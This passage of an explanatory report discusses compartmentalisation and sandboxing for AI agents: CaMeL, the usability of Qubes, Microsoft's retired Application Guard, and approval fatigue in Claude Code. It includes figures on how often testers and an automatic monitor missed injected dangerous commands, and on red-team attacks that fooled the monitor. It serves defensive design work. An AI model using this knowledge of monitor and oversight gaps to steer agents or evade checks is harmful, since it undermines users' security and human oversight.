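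The designs work best when one part of the system can give another a short answer in a fixed format. Wu and colleagues suggest that software could check dates, whole numbers and web addresses, while a person reviews free text. Web addresses need more caution, because even a valid one can leak private data.

CaMeL works least well when the untrusted text is supposed to determine the actions. Suppose a colleague emails the user a list of ten changes to a document, and the user asks the agent to make them. The planning model can't read the email, so it can't plan the changes. The user could check the list and paste it into the request. The list would then be treated as trusted, but the user would be responsible for noticing anything an attacker had added.

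## What compartments cost their users

Compartments create many small jobs for their users, such as checking a colleague's list before pasting it into a request. When these jobs get tedious, people take shortcuts, and a shortcut can remove a boundary even without an attack.

| Job for the user | Tempting shortcut | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where a task belongs | Put several activities in one compartment | One compromised session reaches them all |
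| Logging in again | Keep the agent's old logins, or import them from the regular browser | The agent can use accounts its task doesn't need |
| Moving files | Share a whole folder | The agent can read or change the other files in it |
| Answering prompts | Approve without reading, or turn the prompts off | Harmful actions go ahead |
| Recovering from mistakes | Keep a compartment that may be compromised, to save the work in it | Hostile code or text is still there for the next task |

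### Choosing the right compartment

*Bodies not templates* describes a workshop where a Qubes volunteer showed how she had divided her digital life into public, persistent, pseudonymous and professional identities. The participants then drew their own charts. They enjoyed adding more and more safe spaces, but some struggled to work out how to divide up their identities. One difficulty is that a single task can span several of them. Booking a hotel for a work trip, for example, may involve an employer's calendar, a personal email account and a bank card.

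Qubes OS's *How to organize your qubes* (2022) describes a fictional programmer, Alice, who likes to have a separate qube for building and testing each client's software. Running many qubes at once is cumbersome and uses a lot of memory, so she sometimes uses one for several projects when she decides that more separation isn't "worth the trouble." This may be sensible, but she also downloads other people's code into these qubes, so a malicious package meant for one project could reach another.

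Users also have to keep track of which compartment they are in. Issa, Murray and Ernst (2018), in *In Search of Perfect Users*, tested this with 21 university students on a desktop that shows public and private programs side by side, with colored borders like those in Qubes. The students watched a training video of two and a half minutes, then spent about ten minutes on 11 tasks. Two points in the tasks required a security decision:

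- A game in the public compartment invited students to log in with a private Facebook account. The safe choice was to skip the login, which was also easier.
- The instructions told students to type a private code into a Notepad document, without specifying which one. The public document was already open, so the safe choice took more effort.

Nineteen students made both decisions correctly. The other two put the code in the public document, believing it was the correct one. One of them had asked a researcher whether the public login window was the right one, and the researcher wrongly said yes. In real use, neither student would have had a reason to change the code afterwards.

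Most students took the safe option even when it was harder, which is encouraging. But with only 21 people, an observed error rate of about 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1% to 30%. Issa and colleagues think the observed rate would probably be too high where security is critical. The students had also just been trained, they used a dummy account, and nobody was trying to deceive them, so we don't know whether they would still keep the compartments apart after a month of ordinary work.

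### Setup, logins and files

*Toward a (Secure) Path of Least Resistance* estimates how much time a user spends setting up a sandbox to try new software. Beauchaine and Shue recorded their own key presses and mouse movements in four tools, then assigned each action a standard time, including 1.35 seconds for each pause to think.

Qubes was the quickest to set up, at about 46 seconds, but came third for moving files into the sandbox. VMware and VirtualBox took much longer to create an environment. Docker created one faster than they did, but moving files took a lot of typing.

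Setting up a new sandbox takes an estimated 46 seconds, so doing it for ten tasks a day would take nearly eight minutes. The actual time would be longer, because the estimate assumes the best case and leaves out waiting for the computer. It also can't account for confusion over unfamiliar terms, which Beauchaine and Shue consider a problem in Qubes. Ura Design, which worked on making Qubes easier to use, reports that technical users often use the command line instead of the Qubes menus.

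Beauchaine and Shue designed a simpler interface that asks for the software and files at the start. It cut the estimated time by about two-thirds compared with Qubes, but it was a mock-up with no working sandbox, and they left full user studies for later. They also warn that shared folders may not be read-only by default, so a user in a hurry could give a sandbox more access than intended.

Clean browser profiles also require users to log in again. Trail of Bits recommends keeping an agent's browsing separate from the user's logins, but acknowledges that the repeated logins add friction.

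Deleting a disposable compartment is an easy way to remove hostile code, but it also deletes any work the user hasn't moved out. Keeping results in a shared folder avoids that loss but exposes the folder to the agent's mistakes. Anthropic's Cowork can share a folder in a mode that lets the agent change files but not delete them. This would prevent some accidents, though the agent could presumably still overwrite a file with useless content.

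### Why Microsoft retired Application Guard

With Microsoft Defender Application Guard, users did not have to decide where a website belonged. A company's administrators listed the sites they trusted, and the Edge browser opened every other site in an isolated environment based on a virtual machine. By default, that environment was discarded after use. A version for Microsoft Office opened untrusted documents in the same way.

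Application Guard administrators had to decide what could cross the container's boundary. Optional settings let users copy and paste, print, or keep downloads and cookies for the next session. Microsoft's *Application Guard settings* describes each option as "effectively poking a hole" in the container and recommends leaving it off unless the user needs it.

A missing dot in the list of trusted sites could also make Edge trust an attacker's site. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, an entry for ".contoso.com" also matched spearphishingcontoso.com, because that name ends in "contoso.com". Starting the entry with two dots would have limited it to Contoso's own subdomains.

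Microsoft decided to stop developing Application Guard for Office in November 2023 and for Edge in December 2023, according to its *Deprecated features*. Application Guard was no longer available in the Windows 11 release of October 2024. Microsoft (2026) announced that Edge would drop its remaining support for Application Guard in late September 2026. Office documents that used to open in Application Guard now open in Protected View, according to Microsoft's *Application Guard for Office is being removed* (2025).

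Microsoft gave two main reasons for deprecating Application Guard. The company wanted to "streamline our security offerings" and concentrate on more advanced protection, Microsoft employee Wagensonner wrote in *Deprecation of Microsoft Defender Application Guard* (2025). Neowin's *Microsoft Windows 11 24H2 ditches Defender Application Guard* (2024) quotes a statement giving the second reason, that Edge had become "very secure without needing Application Guard." Microsoft pointed to features that block known malicious sites, catch mistyped addresses, protect sensitive data and turn off a part of the browser that is prone to memory bugs.

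These features don't replace a separate virtual machine. Wagensonner acknowledges that none of the alternatives is a one-to-one replacement, and that blocking sites by reputation doesn't stop attacks on unknown flaws the way isolation can. One alternative, Windows Sandbox, doesn't open untrusted sites automatically, so users have to decide when to use it.

Neither reason for the withdrawal was that people found Application Guard slow or inconvenient. In its 2026 notice, Microsoft expects the final removal to affect few devices, but it attributes this to the feature being off by default and already gone from newer versions of Windows. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that users rejected isolation.

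### Approving without reading

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But by June, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and these rules were often broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

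In a more direct test of people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits earlier research on frequent prompts cited by Roesner and Kohlbrenner. But about 83% of testers who saw the command early in a session didn't reject it either, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have understood the command, or may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs.

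The study also tested auto mode, in which a model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. People working on their own code might also be more careful than paid testers. Still, the test conditions alone probably don't explain such a large difference.

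Brave avoids site-by-site prompts for a similar reason. It objects to repeated prompts that give the user little context and rarely signal real danger, so it prompts only for actions that its checking model flags. The user can also watch or pause the agent at any time. Brave may reconsider site-by-site prompts after hearing from users and researchers.

Asking people to inspect more material doesn't necessarily help. Trail of Bits suggests showing users the exact text of an attachment before the agent reads it, which would reveal hidden instructions. But the company expects people to accept long documents blindly, which it calls "security theater." It thinks the idea would work better for short texts, or if software highlighted suspicious passages.

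### Confirmation or a fixed boundary

People who favor frequent confirmation want the user to stay in charge of each step. A user may know that an email address belongs to a former employee, or that a file is the only copy. A sandbox that permits email and file editing wouldn't stop an agent from writing to that address or overwriting that file. But confirmation works only if the user understands the request and is there to answer it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that someone who has to approve every command can't start a large task and walk away.

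A fixed boundary works as well on the two-hundredth command as on the first, even when the user is away. In Anthropic's internal use, Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented, and people outside the company may do work that needs more exceptions to the boundary.

The boundary also blocks some legitimate work. According to Anthropic's documentation, Docker and a common tool for watching file changes don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance," because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A developer who gets tired of this may let a troublesome program run outside the sandbox, without its limits.

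### Fewer prompts at the boundary

Claude Code can combine the two approaches. In one mode, it runs commands inside the sandbox without asking for approval, and prompts the user only when a command needs something outside the sandbox, such as a new website, or tries to delete a critical folder. The user gets fewer prompts, and each is more likely to concern something unusual.

The user can allow a new website once or permanently. Permanent approval saves time, but it lets the agent reach the site during later tasks too. If a programmer permanently allows a file-sharing site in order to download one package, a steered agent could send files there a month later. Allowing the site once would be safer if the programmer doesn't expect to need it again.

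Automatic checks can reduce the prompts further, but having a person also review every command may add little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of them. Using both would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). A sandbox could limit the damage from some of the remaining 110.

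The automatic check can't replace the sandbox either. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with attacks designed to fool it. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

People may also supervise better when they don't have to approve each step. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests they watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. A sandbox limits what the agent can damage before they notice. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and more agents work at once.

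Asking about larger decisions may be another good use of people's attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A product could therefore ask the user to approve a plan together with the sites and folders it needs, then restrict the agent to those sites and folders without further prompts. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.
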